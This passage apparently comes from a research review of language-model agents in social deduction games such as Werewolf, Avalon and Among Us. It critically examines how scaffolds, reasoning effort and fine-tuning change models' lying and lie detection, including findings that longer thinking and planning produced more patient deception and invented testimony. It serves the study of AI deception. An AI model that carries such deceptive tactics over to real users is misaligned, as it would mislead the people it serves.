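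$R_{\text{read}}$ scores the model's guesses about roles, and $R_{\text{inf}}$ measures whether later votes go the way the model intended. $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards useful events such as voting out an opponent or protecting a teammate. The two penalties are for invalid output and for revealing secret information in public. The $\lambda$ weights set how much each part counts.

| Game | Win rate at the start | Win rate at the end |
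|---|---|---|
| Six-player Werewolf | About 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Nine-player Werewolf | About 10% | 95–100% |
| Avalon | Near 0 | 65–75% |

These are by far the largest gains from training in this literature. Zhang and colleagues stress that winning was not part of the reward, so the win rate is a separate check on whether the trained skills matter. In Werewolf, the win rate is less independent of the reward than this suggests, because the good side wins by voting out the werewolves and $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards voting out an opponent.

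Some of the improvement may also come from learning the output format. At the start of training in six-player Werewolf, the role-guessing score was about 0.05. Naming suspects at random would score several times that, so the untrained model was probably failing to give usable answers in many games. A model that can't fill in its list of suspects may also have trouble casting a valid vote.

The trained model still uses the scaffold, which prompts it to write down its beliefs about roles and the effect it wants a statement to have. Zhang and colleagues also gave untrained models these prompts, with much smaller gains. Training therefore made the model better at carrying out the steps, which the prompts still specify.

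### New opponents and familiar teammates

To test whether the gains held against other opponents, Zhang and colleagues had the good side trained in nine-player Werewolf play 100 games against each of nine models that had not been its direct training opponent. It won 72% of its games against Kimi-K2.5, 81% against Qwen3-Next-80B, and between 87% and 96% against the other seven. Qwen3.7-Max, a large commercial model, won 6 of its 100 games as the werewolves.

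The policy doesn't depend on the mistakes of one opponent, but the nine opponents are not very varied. Seven belong to the Qwen family. The other two are GLM-4-9B, a small model that lost 90% of its games, and Kimi-K2.5, which did best. Zhang and colleagues did not run the untrained good side against the same nine models, so the size of the gain against each is unknown. The untrained model's 10% win rate against the training opponents suggests that the gain was large.

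What the good side learned is less certain. In all of these games, every good player was a copy of one trained model and every werewolf was a different model. A player could therefore find the werewolves by noticing whose writing differed from its own, and the reward for naming roles would encourage this. The method would also work against any new opponent, as long as the good players were all copies of the same model. The results don't show that the model used it, but the design can't rule it out. Mixed teams like those in MaKTO's random-seat games would be a good test, as would having the trained model play both sides.

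Uniform teams affect the influence score as well. In the nine-player games, the other players voted as the trained model intended 58% to 73% of the time, but most of them were copies of it. The copies may have learned to follow one another as much as to persuade. GRAIL, the factor-graph agent for Avalon, also did much better alongside copies of itself.

Ratings of whole games give some independent support. Evaluators who didn't know which version they were seeing scored the nine-player games from 1 to 5, and the average score for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52 after training. Scores for strategic correctness rose by about the same amount, while the increase for human-like play was small and not statistically significant. The paper attributes all 178 ratings to invited people, but one of its checks excludes games because the evaluator was related to an opponent, Qwen3.7-Plus, which makes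 sense only if a language model gave some of the ratings. The 74 matched pairs in what the paper calls its scalable evaluation would account for 148 such ratings.

Even the trained model's average is low for a team that wins nearly all its games. Zhang and colleagues report that the model makes repetitive accusations and abruptly changes its suspicions. The werewolves it faced apparently could not exploit these habits, but people might. No one has yet tested this good team in games with human players.

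## Effects on lying and effects on detection

Most experiments on these scaffolds report win rates, but the evil side's win rate is a poor measure of lying. If a seven-player village votes at random and its seer keeps quiet, the werewolves win 11 games in 12, even if they never speak. A scaffold that makes villagers reason worse therefore raises the werewolves' win rate, just as better lying would.

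### What an evil-side win measures

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a game small enough to separate these causes. The game has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors each speak twice and then vote. The mafioso and the detective have a clear incentive to vote against each other, so the remaining villager's vote decides the game.

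In their model, the mafioso's chance of winning, $p$, follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

where $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Suppose $m$ is one point lower than $d$. The mafioso wins 27% of games if $v$ is 1, 12% if $v$ is 2, and 50% if $v$ is 0, although its skill at lying is the same in all three cases.

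Costa and Vicente call $v$ "detection", but "responsiveness" might be a better name. If the mafioso is one point more skilful than the detective, increasing $v$ from 1 to 2 raises the mafioso's win rate from 73% to 88%.

They fitted the formula to 14,000 games with ten models. Its typical error in predicting combinations of models left out of the fit was about 9 percentage points, partly due to chance because each combination had only 100 games. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, which is about chance. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini announced its result in the first round of 99.8% of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games. A mafioso facing Llama 3.1 8B often won without having to answer an accusation. Detectives gained 7 points when they spoke last. The main games all used one prompt, so these results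 compare models within a single scaffold.

The good side's scaffold can have the same effect. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, in which two impostors (the evil side) try to kill six crewmates. The crewmates win by completing tasks or voting out the impostors. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role, the impostors won 60% of 48 games against a crew that kept a belief record and planned one step at a time. The impostors won 25% against a crew with a plain memory of recent events and a long-term plan. They used the same 16 scaffolds in both sets of games. With Qwen3.6-27B, the same change to the crew raised the impostors' win rate slightly, from 44% to 52%.

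These results had little to do with catching liars. The crew won 105 of the 192 games, 98 by finishing the tasks and only 7 by voting out the impostors. None of those 7 wins were with GPT-4.1-mini.

### Checking statements against the record

A more direct measure is to compare each statement with the true roles and events. This requires a full log of the game and a reliable way to extract claims from speech. To distinguish lies from errors, researchers also need evidence of what the speaker knew.

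*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a game similar to Among Us with five good players and one evil one. GPT-5.5 extracts claims from each speech, such as where the speaker was or whom it saw. Ordinary code then compares the claims with the logged movements and marks each one true, false, wrong about the room, true only briefly, or impossible to verify.

In 270 games with three vision-language models (models that also read images), even the most accurate model got 15.1% of its checkable claims about locations wrong. Good players have little reason to lie about where they were, so many of the false claims must be honest mistakes. Counting every false claim as a lie would therefore overstate deception. Comparing how often evil and good players on the same model make false claims would help separate lies from mistakes, though it would still miss true statements that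 mislead.

Yuan and colleagues also checked the basis for accusations. The accuser had seen relevant evidence in 45.0% of cases, relied on someone else's testimony from the same meeting in 43.4%, and had neither in the remaining 11.5%. An accusation can be correct without any basis, so vote accuracy doesn't show how often accusations had one. These rates describe three models, all using the same agent design.

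### Asking the speaker and the listeners

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tries to establish intent by asking the speaker. In its eight-player Werewolf games, each speaker privately labels its own statement as honest or as an omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. Every other player privately judges whether the statement was deceptive and rates its suspicion from 0 to 1. Each statement therefore gives one score for lying and another for detection.

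The program also keeps a running suspicion score, with a weight of 0.7 on the newest rating and 0.3 on the previous score. If an observer's suspicion of a player is 0.4 and the observer rates the player's next statement 0.9, the new score is 0.75.

The design is useful, but the self-labels don't seem to identify lies. Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%), nearly the same rate as the werewolves' 56 of 74 (76%). Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers report hedging and cautious omissions as deception, which makes the labels weak evidence of how often werewolves lie.

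The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives a deception rate of 31% for werewolves, less than half the rate in the table by role. That table's caption refers to 100 games, but the table covers 324 statements, which would be about ten games at the paper's own average of 32.4 statements per game.

The detection results are weaker than they look. Agarwal and colleagues report that 71–73% of the statements observers flagged were ones the speaker had labelled deceptive. But about 72% of all judgements were of statements labelled deceptive, so flagging at random would do equally well. The paper's raw counts are slightly better: observers flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones.

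Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that listeners catch fabrications more reliably than omissions, but their table shows the opposite. Observers flagged 40% of fabrications, 58% of omissions and 51% of honest statements. All these results come from one scaffold and an unnamed model.

### Vague answers and outright lies

Silence and vagueness can also protect an evil player, and in one large experiment vagueness was far more common than lying. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2. They divided deceptive statements into falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) and equivocation (being vague or noncommittal). One example they give of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what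 happened."

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify. None of the three predicted who would win.

Games with more ejections had more equivocation (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more speech of every kind.

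Gemini assigned the labels, which matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements. If falsification is as rare as reported, that sample would contain only about one case, too few to show whether Gemini detects outright lies. A false alibi also reads like a true one to anyone who doesn't know where the speaker was, so if Gemini labelled statements from the text alone, it probably missed some false alibis.

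Milkowski and Weninger acknowledge that they tested only one model. They didn't vary the scaffold either, so their finding describes Llama 3.2 with one set of prompts.

Ahn and colleagues found almost the reverse. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, labelled about 4,500 acts of spoken deception in their 192 games, 92% as falsification and 1.4% as equivocation. A little of the difference comes from their definitions, which class hedged speech as concealment. Counting it as equivocation instead would raise equivocation to about 8%.

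The prompts may explain more, because half of the impostor scaffolds in *Lies We Can See* included deception tactics with worked examples, which could encourage players to lie outright. The models and the form of the game also differed, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

The kind of lie also seems to depend on the model. Mittal reused WOLF's software, including its self-labels, for the ten-player Werewolf game with a Jester. GPT-4.1 mostly labelled its deceptive statements as distortion or strategic deception and never as fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled about 62% of its Jester's statements as fabrication, and Llama-3.3-70B favoured misdirection. These proportions changed little between roles, or when the Jester received lessons from earlier games. Self-labels are unreliable, as the villagers in *WOLF* show, but the models differed too much under the same instructions to support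 the claim that language models in general equivocate more than they lie.

### Outside readers

Another method is to give a finished transcript to a reader who doesn't know the roles and ask who was evil. Researchers need only the transcripts and the true roles, though the games must be similar in length and style for a fair comparison.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, used this method to compare GPT-4o with people. They ran 35 games of Mafia with ten GPT-4o players, two of them mafia, and took 28 usable human games from an existing collection. The scaffold used separate prompts for deciding whether to speak, writing the message and voting. GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript up to a given day and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one was mafia.

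| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

GPT-4-Turbo named both mafia members in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people do.

The evidence for this is weak. The 6-point difference in the "All transcripts" row has a margin of error of about 14 points even if every transcript counts as independent, but they aren't, because each game supplied up to four overlapping transcripts. Subtracting the random baselines reduces the difference to about 4 points. On day 4, the reader did better on the GPT-4o games, though only nine of those games and eight human ones lasted that long.

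The transcripts are also very different. GPT-4o's players wrote about 110 words per message and roughly 29,500 per game, while the human players wrote about 6 words per message and 430 per game. Kao and colleagues argue that length did not overwhelm the reader, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. That makes overload less likely, but the two sets of transcripts still aren't comparable. Ten copies of GPT-4o also probably write more alike than ten strangers do, which would hide a mafia member regardless of its skill.

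Kao and colleagues treat everything a mafia player says as a lie. A player who says only true things and attracts no attention would therefore count as a good liar. GPT-4-Turbo also used the other players' votes and accusations as evidence, so innocent players who accuse the wrong person can distort the measure, just as they can distort a win rate. The experiment used one model in one scaffold for all the players, and does not show what the scaffold contributed.

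### From suspicion to a vote

A win rate combines several stages of detection. A player may notice that someone is behaving oddly, work out that person's role, and then vote accordingly. Asking each player for private role guesses just before every vote separates working out roles from voting, but it takes extra model calls, and writing down the guess may change the vote. Counting votes against evil players requires no extra calls, only the game log and the true roles.

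The Jester role shows unusually clearly that the most suspicious player is not always the right one to vote out. Voting for that player is reasonable in an ordinary game, but the Jester wins if the others vote it out, so the village must keep it in the game even when it looks the most suspicious.

Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager in games between GPT-4.1 agents. The villagers won all 11, compared with 35% of similar games with a Jester. The Jester gives the village an extra way to lose, so even excellent players would probably win less often with one in the game, but the size of the drop suggests that the villagers had relied on suspicion alone. The other players found the Jester about as suspicious as the werewolves, and both much more suspicious than the villagers and the doctor.

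The werewolves had more information because they knew each other. A very suspicious player who is not a fellow werewolf is quite likely to be the Jester, and the prompts for all other roles included a warning about voting for the Jester. Yet GPT-4.1's werewolves voted to remove the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, immediately losing the game. The rate was 20–30% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 30–40% for Llama-3.3-70B.

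Failure to identify the Jester may explain part of this. DeepSeek-V3.1, acting as an outside judge, named the Jester's role correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 84% for villagers. Mittal treats 25% as chance level because there are four roles, but the chance level depends on how often the judge guesses "Jester". One player in ten is the Jester, and a judge that gave that label to 10% of players at random would identify 10% of Jesters. The transcripts may therefore contain more evidence of the Jester's role than Mittal concludes, though the Jester was clearly hard for the judge to recognise.

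Mittal varied only the Jester's list of lessons in the scaffold. Adding or removing the Jester changes the game rather than the scaffold, so that comparison describes GPT-4.1 in one scaffold.

### Detectors trained on tactics and beliefs

A detector can also work on recorded games, so that the lies are the same for every version of the detector. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 250 five-player Avalon games for this purpose in *AVCORP*. Each game has two evil players and no special roles. One good player, the Investigator, tries to identify the evil pair.

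Code first sets the roles, teams, votes and quest results. For most of the games, language models then write the other players' statements, each based on one of 37 tactics. These include honest tactics, such as sharing evidence, and deceptive ones, such as cherry-picking or accusing the accuser.

After each round, GPT-5.4 writes the Investigator's reasoning without seeing the roles. For each player, it gives one explanation that assumes the player is good, one that assumes the player is evil, a level of suspicion, and an estimate of what the player believes. For strong suspects, it also covers what they want others to believe. The reasoning combines first-order and second-order perspective-taking, but only for detection.

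Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of the games. One version learned to write the reasoning, and another also learned to name the tactic behind each statement. They tested both on the 25 held-out games and on 20 six-player games between people. The table shows how often each detector named exactly the two evil players at the end. The trained versions shown used the set of rewards, out of two tried, that gave better results on the held-out games.

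| Detector | Generated games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning prompt | 24% | 40% |
| Untrained, tactic prompt | 48% | 20% |
| Trained on reasoning | 64% | 40% |
| Trained on reasoning and tactics | 72% | 35% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 10% |

The best detector solved 18 of the 25 generated games, the same number as the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too small to mean much.

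The detectors' skill transferred only partly to games between people. Training raised their average F1 score across all rounds of these games from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60, but their final verdicts in the table were no more accurate than those of the untrained model with the reasoning prompt. The generated liars follow assigned tactics and write like the few models that produced them, so a detector may partly learn their style.

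Saad and colleagues varied the prompt for the untrained model. Asking it to name tactics as well as reason doubled its score on the 25 generated games and halved it on the 20 human ones. With so few games, either change could be due to chance, but together they show that it is risky to treat one prompt's score as the model's ability to detect lies.

They also had GPT-5.4 write two versions of the reasoning, one with a ReAct prompt and one with a prompt based on ReCon. On a checklist of four criteria, ReAct averaged 3.9 and ReCon 3.8. Most pairs tied with full marks, and after tie-breaking the judge chose ReCon in 64% of all pairs. The judge knew the true roles and used them to break ties, but two human annotators who didn't know them made nearly the same choices on a sample of 100 pairs. This is mild evidence that ReCon's extra steps improve the written case against a suspect, though the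 comparison didn't measure how often each method finds the liars.

### Do scaffolds help detection more than lying?

Wang and colleagues concluded that ReCon was relatively better at detecting deception than at producing it. Testing this more widely requires giving each side the same scaffold addition in turn. Several experiments come close, although they measure win rates rather than deception or detection directly. The table gives each side's gain in percentage points.

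| Addition to the scaffold | Good side | Evil side |
|---|---|---|
| Selector, varied candidates and deduction (Xu, Yu and colleagues) | +14 | +16 |
| ReCon instead of ReAct in Werewolf (Xu, Yu and colleagues) | +4 | +7 |
| Memory agent (*EvolveMAS*) | +8 | +24 |
| Strategy learning in Avalon (Lan and colleagues) | +40 | +40 |
| Belief summary for one side only (Gao and colleagues) | +5 | −11 |

Only the belief summary favoured the good side, mainly because the werewolves did worse when they received it. In the other rows, the evil side gained at least as much as the good side. Differences in starting win rates don't explain this in the first row, where the scaffold roughly doubled each side's odds of winning.

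These results count against the claim, but they compare the two sides' overall performance, which depends on more than lying and detection. Good players also have to persuade one another, and evil players have to choose whom to kill. The sides also affect each other. In the experience-pool study, the werewolves' use of camouflage changed even though only the villagers' scaffold had been altered.

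Some results seem to support the claim but can't test it. The factor-graph agent by Rahimirad and colleagues is good at finding evil players, but it has never played as one. *AVCORP* has no trained liar to compare with its trained detectors. ReCon's better concealment scores come from Merlin and Percival hiding their roles, not from evil players. Zhang and colleagues improved both role inference and vote steering, but did so by changing the model's weights, and the two scores have no common scale.

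*Lies We Can See* (Ahn et al.) provides more direct evidence about lying because it varied the impostors' scaffold while keeping the model fixed. Long-term planning and reflection after meetings each raised the impostors' win rate by about 9 percentage points, but either gain could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.096). The prompt with deception tactics and worked examples had no clear benefit. Long-term planning also increased several kinds of falsification, such as inventing eyewitness testimony or backing up a partner's story, and most of these were weakly associated with winning.

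Mittal's lessons also helped the Jester, a deceptive role, in most tests. But the Jester wants people to suspect it, so the gain may not carry over to a werewolf, who has to appear innocent.

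## Separating the scaffold's share from the model's share

Researchers have to vary both the model and the scaffold in the same experiment to separate their contributions. An ablation only measures how much part of a scaffold helps one model, and a ranking of models only compares them within one scaffold.

### A design that could answer the question

The basic design is a grid, which statisticians call a factorial design. Every model plays with every scaffold, and each pairing fills one cell. If $Y_{ms}$ is the win rate of model $m$ with scaffold $s$, then

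$$Y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model is above or below that average, and $\beta_s$ is the same for the scaffold. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is how much better or worse the pair does than the first three terms add up to, and $\varepsilon_{ms}$ is random variation.

A study needs to test every combination of model and scaffold because the scaffold's effect can depend on the model. Suppose a scaffold raises a weak model's score from 20% to 30% and a strong model's from 40% to 70%. The scaffold adds 10 points for the weak model and 30 for the strong one, and switching to the strong model adds 20 points without the scaffold and 40 with it. A study that tested only three of the four combinations would find just one figure for each effect, and could report it as if it applied in general.

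The opponents also have to be the same in every cell. In *CaM-Wolf*, a ReAct agent on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct won 36% of its games as the village against ReAct agents on GPT-4o-mini, but only 18% against ReAct agents on GPT-4o. As the werewolves, it won 88% and 70%, respectively. Changing only the opponents' model lowered the win rate by 18 points on either side, which is more than most of the scaffold effects in this literature.

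Paired seeds remove luck in the deal of roles, but they may not greatly reduce the number of games needed. In the 200 paired games by Gao and colleagues, the same side won in both conditions 121 times, compared with about 113 expected from the two win rates if the outcomes were independent. Pairing therefore reduced the number of games needed by only about 10%, presumably because the model's random choices soon make two games with the same deal diverge.

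Experiments also need to control for the extra text that most scaffolds make a model write. Ellawela's Avalon experiments show how much extra computation can change play. GPT-5.1 played 18 five-player games with the same ReAct scaffold at low, medium or high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before answering. Average thinking time per decision rose from 7.5 seconds at low effort to 37.5 at medium and 107 at high.

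At low reasoning effort, evil players never let an early quest succeed in order to win trust. They did so in 5 of 6 games at medium effort and 4 of 6 at high effort. The absence at low effort was probably due to chance, since the rate was 36% in 76 other five-player games at that level, but the combined 9 of 12 games at medium and high effort is still well above 36%. Thinking longer seems to have produced more patient deception without any prompt asking for it. The Assassin's guesses about Merlin also improved, from 67% correct at low effort to 75% at medium and 100% at high, but there were only three or four guesses at each level.

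An equal-computation control would give the plain agent as many tokens as the scaffolded one, without restricting how it used them. If the plain agent then played as well as the scaffolded one, designers could replace the scaffold with a larger reasoning budget.

A placebo prompt keeps the format of the real prompt but replaces its content. If the real prompt tells the model to estimate how likely each player is to be a werewolf, the placebo could tell it to estimate how often each player has spoken, under the same headings and at the same length. Equal gains from both would mean that the role estimates didn't matter, and that the gain came from the layout, the extra text or considering each player in turn. The shuffled beliefs that Gao and colleagues propose would be a placebo for a belief state. As a placebo for an experience pool, the program could retrieve past games at random.

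Measuring beliefs is also difficult, because asking an agent to state its suspicions before voting already gives it a small scaffold. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) avoids this by questioning each living agent on a copy of its conversation after every public statement, so the questions and answers never enter the history from which the game continues. It also compares games with and without the questions to check that the probing leaves play unchanged. Researchers could use this method to compare the beliefs of a plain agent with those of an agent that writes its beliefs down.

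Researchers need about 350 games per condition to detect a single 10-point gain. To detect that a scaffold helps one model 10 points more than it helps another, they need roughly 700 games in each of four cells, or about 2,800 in total. None of the grids below comes close to that total.

### Five small models and four prompts

The most complete grid of prompts and models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested their prompts on five small open models before turning to reinforcement fine-tuning. In each condition, one model played the good side in Werewolf, while the rules, role distribution, opponents and text-generation settings stayed the same.

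The role-reading prompt makes the agent keep explicit beliefs about who holds which role, which is first-order perspective-taking. The influence-planning prompt makes it decide what effect a statement should have on other players' beliefs or actions. This is related to second-order perspective-taking, but the agent only has to state an aim, not predict how others will react. The full scaffold combines both prompts. The table shows how often the good side won.

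| Model | No scaffold | Role reading | Influence planning | Both | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% | +13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% | +8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% | +13 |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% | +3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% | +5 |
| Average | 18.6% | 23.4% | 19.9% | 27.0% | +8.4 |

"No scaffold" means only that the agents lacked these two prompts. The program still gave them the rules and the game log and converted their replies into legal moves.

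The paper doesn't give the number of games per cell. Nineteen of the twenty win rates are whole percentages, which suggests 100 games each. Some of them are odd, and 50 games could give only even percentages. The remaining rate, 21.5%, would fit 43 wins in 200 games.

At 100 games per cell, the 13-point gains are about two standard errors, just enough for statistical significance, and GLM-4-9B's 3-point gain could easily be chance. The average gain is more certain because it uses all the games in the two columns. Its margin of error is about 5 points, so the full scaffold probably added between 3 and 14 points for models of this kind.

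Influence planning had a less consistent effect. On its own, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate by 9 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by the same amount, from 21% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when an agent has poor beliefs, planning how to persuade makes it better at leading the village towards the wrong player. This explanation is plausible and fits well with Qwen3-4B's rise to 34% with both prompts. But the drop to 12% is only about 1.7 standard errors, and with fifteen comparisons against the baseline, one drop of that size could well be chance. Qwen3-4B may also have had trouble with the format of the influence prompt. Counting invalid moves in each condition would help to separate these explanations.

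Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the two prompts complement each other. Across the five models, the separate prompts produced average gains of 4.8 and 1.3 points, which sum to 6.1, while the full scaffold produced 8.4. Qwen3-4B accounts for all of the extra 2.3 points. For the other four models, the full scaffold's average gain was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

The grid has fixed opponents but no placebo or equal-computation condition. Both prompts have the model write additional private text, and it writes the most under the full scaffold, so the 8.4-point gain could come partly from the extra writing. The result measures the effect of adding these prompts to a small model, but doesn't show that reasoning about roles and influence produced the gain.

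### Dividing up the variation

Zhang and colleagues don't calculate how much of the variation in win rates comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, but their table has enough data to do so. The ten cells with either no scaffold or the full one average 22.8%, and those with the full scaffold average 4.2 points more than that. Qwen2.5-7B averages 30.5% over its two cells, 7.7 points above the overall average. Adding both effects to the overall average predicts a win rate of 34.7% for Qwen2.5-7B with the full scaffold. It won 37%, so the remaining 2.3 points are due to chance or an interaction between model and scaffold.

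Squaring each of the three contributions and adding them up over all ten cells gives the following division:

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 281.6 | 56% |
| Scaffold | 176.4 | 35% |
| Interaction and chance | 41.6 | 8% |

With 100 games per cell, chance alone would add about 68 to the last row on average. The observed 42 is lower, so the grid provides no evidence that the full scaffold suits some of these models better than others. Chance also inflates the other two rows. Subtracting its expected contribution leaves about 57% for the model and 43% for the scaffold.

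These percentages depend heavily on what the grid includes. The next table repeats the calculation with other selections, one of which includes a hypothetical sixth model that wins 60% of its games without the scaffold and 68.4% with it.

| Cells compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weakest models, none or both prompts | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| All five models, none or both prompts | 56% | 35% | 8% |
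| All five and the imagined strong model, none or both prompts | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| All five models, none or influence planning only | 74% | 1% | 25% |

The scaffold adds 8.4 points to the imagined model, the same as it adds to the average real one, yet its share falls from 35% to 6% because the differences between models are much larger. A researcher who compares similar models will therefore find that the scaffold matters most, while one who compares a 4-billion-parameter model with the best commercial system will find that the model matters most.

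A gain in points is therefore more useful than a share. The gain still depends on the opponents and the baseline win rate, but adding an unrelated model to the experiment doesn't change it.

### A smaller grid with larger models

*CaM-Wolf* reports part of a grid for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, two much larger models from 2024. Each agent played 50 games on each side. SLA is the agent with a trained selector by Xu, Yu and colleagues.

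| Agent | Opponent | Village wins | Werewolf wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-72B | ReAct, GPT-4o | 18% | 70% |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | ReAct, GPT-4o | 28% | 72% |
| ReCon, GPT-4o | ReAct, GPT-4o | 34% | 80% |
| SLA, GPT-4o | ReAct, GPT-4o | 34% | 86% |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-72B | ReAct, Qwen2.5-72B | 24% | 76% |
| ReCon, Qwen2.5-72B | ReAct, Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 80% |
| SLA, Qwen2.5-72B | ReAct, Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 84% |

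The first four rows have the same opponent, so they can be compared directly. Replacing Qwen with GPT-4o in the ReAct agent raised its average win rate across both sides by 6 points. Keeping GPT-4o and replacing ReAct with ReCon raised it by 7, and replacing ReAct with SLA raised it by 10. A better scaffold thus raised the win rate by about as much as this change of model did, although each difference has a margin of error of about 14 points.

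The model and the scaffold also seem to help different sides. GPT-4o added 10 points as the village and 2 as werewolves, while SLA added 6 as the village and 14 as werewolves. With 50 games per side, this is only weak evidence.

ReCon and SLA added 4 and 7 points on Qwen, slightly less than on GPT-4o. However, the last three agents played against Qwen, and *CaM-Wolf* didn't test ReCon or SLA on Qwen against GPT-4o opponents. The difference could therefore be due to the scaffolds helping GPT-4o more or to the change in opponents.

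### The MindGames competition

*MINDGAMES* (2026), by Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, provides evidence about newer models from a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, to which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. One track used Secret Mafia, a game like Werewolf in which two mafia members face a doctor, a detective and two plain villagers. The other track used three games without hidden roles. Each track had an Efficient division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and an Unlimited division for any model.

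The leading Secret Mafia entries used these methods:

| Division and team | Base model | What the team added | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, RLGaming | Qwen3-8B | Memory, role guesses, fine-tuning | 73% of 130 |
| Efficient, Tungsten | Qwen3-8B | Private reasoning kept apart from speech | 64% of 132 |
| Efficient, Odyssean | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning | 46% of 106 |
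| Unlimited, Phoebus | Probably GPT-5-mini | Reviewer, graph of alliances, choice of tone | 83% of 52 |
| Unlimited, CerebrAI | GPT-5 | Filtered log, three kinds of reasoning | 82% of 50 |
| Unlimited, RLGaming | GPT-5-nano | Parsed game state, beliefs, plans, learned advice | 75% of 52 |

The Phoebus agent, Revac_8, starts with a reviewer that looks for contradictions and estimates every player's role. A memory module keeps a profile of each player and a graph of who has accused, defended or voted with whom. Another module chooses a tone, such as aggressive, withdrawn or sceptical, and a separate call then writes the statement or vote. CerebrAI's agent filters the log down to votes, accusations and inconsistencies before it reasons. It then generates hypotheses about what the players might be planning, tests them against the players' behaviour, and looks for statements that break a player's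 usual pattern.

Across both tracks, four of the six best Efficient entries used fine-tuning on games, while five of the six best Unlimited entries used none. The organisers conclude that training is especially valuable for small models and that larger ones can compete by using prompts and other structure. These counts show what successful teams chose but don't measure how much each method contributed. Teams using GPT-5 could not change its weights as freely as those of an open model, so they had more reason to work on the scaffold.

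The Secret Mafia ranking also depends on how reliably agents avoid invalid actions. In the final stage, 50.3% of the games contained at least one. The best Efficient agent made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129 of them, and 61 ended because of an opponent's fatal error. Games that stopped early lasted fewer than 3 turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. The organisers call this an error-survival confound and advise against reading the ranking as a measure of social skill.

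An output check is part of the scaffold, so surviving other agents' mistakes is in a sense a benefit of scaffolding. That benefit would be very small against opponents that always made legal moves.

### With and without the scaffold

Some teams also tested their agents piece by piece, and *MINDGAMES* reports three such tests with win rates. Two used small GPT-5 models, which are reasoning models, so they come closest to testing scaffolds on recent commercial systems. Each version includes the additions above it, except that the two-agent system replaced a single agent.

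| Base model | Version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original prompt | 21.7% |
| | Refined prompt | 25.0% |
| | Memory and role deduction | 16.7% |
| | Fine-tuning | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Minimal prompt | 15.0% |
| | Hand-written strategy advice | 31.6% |
| | Two-agent system | 70.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | ReAct | 52% |
| | Parsed game state | 62% |
| | Beliefs, goals and plans | 70% |
| | Advice learned from self-play | 78% |

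RLGaming gave Qwen3-8B a memory that stores compressed statements and a one-line guess about each player's role. Adding this memory lowered the win rate, but fine-tuning the model on games played by the larger gpt-oss-120b then raised it sharply. Tungsten's agent also did worse when it could write notes for later turns than when it could only reason privately before speaking. From these two cases, the organisers conclude that memory and structured reasoning often hurt performance unless the model has been trained to use them.

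The evidence for a harmful effect is weaker than that suggests. RLGaming's percentages are each consistent with a sample of 60 games, and at that size the fall from 25.0% to 16.7% is well within the margin of error. The rise to 45.0% is clearly significant, but RLGaming doesn't report results for a fine-tuned agent without the memory, so training may have taught the model either to use its memory or to play better with or without it.

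Tungsten came close to running a proper grid of models and prompts. It tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from 8 to 884 tokens long, and Qwen did better in five of six conditions. But the paper gives no win rates for these comparisons, so readers can't tell how much the model and the prompt each contributed.

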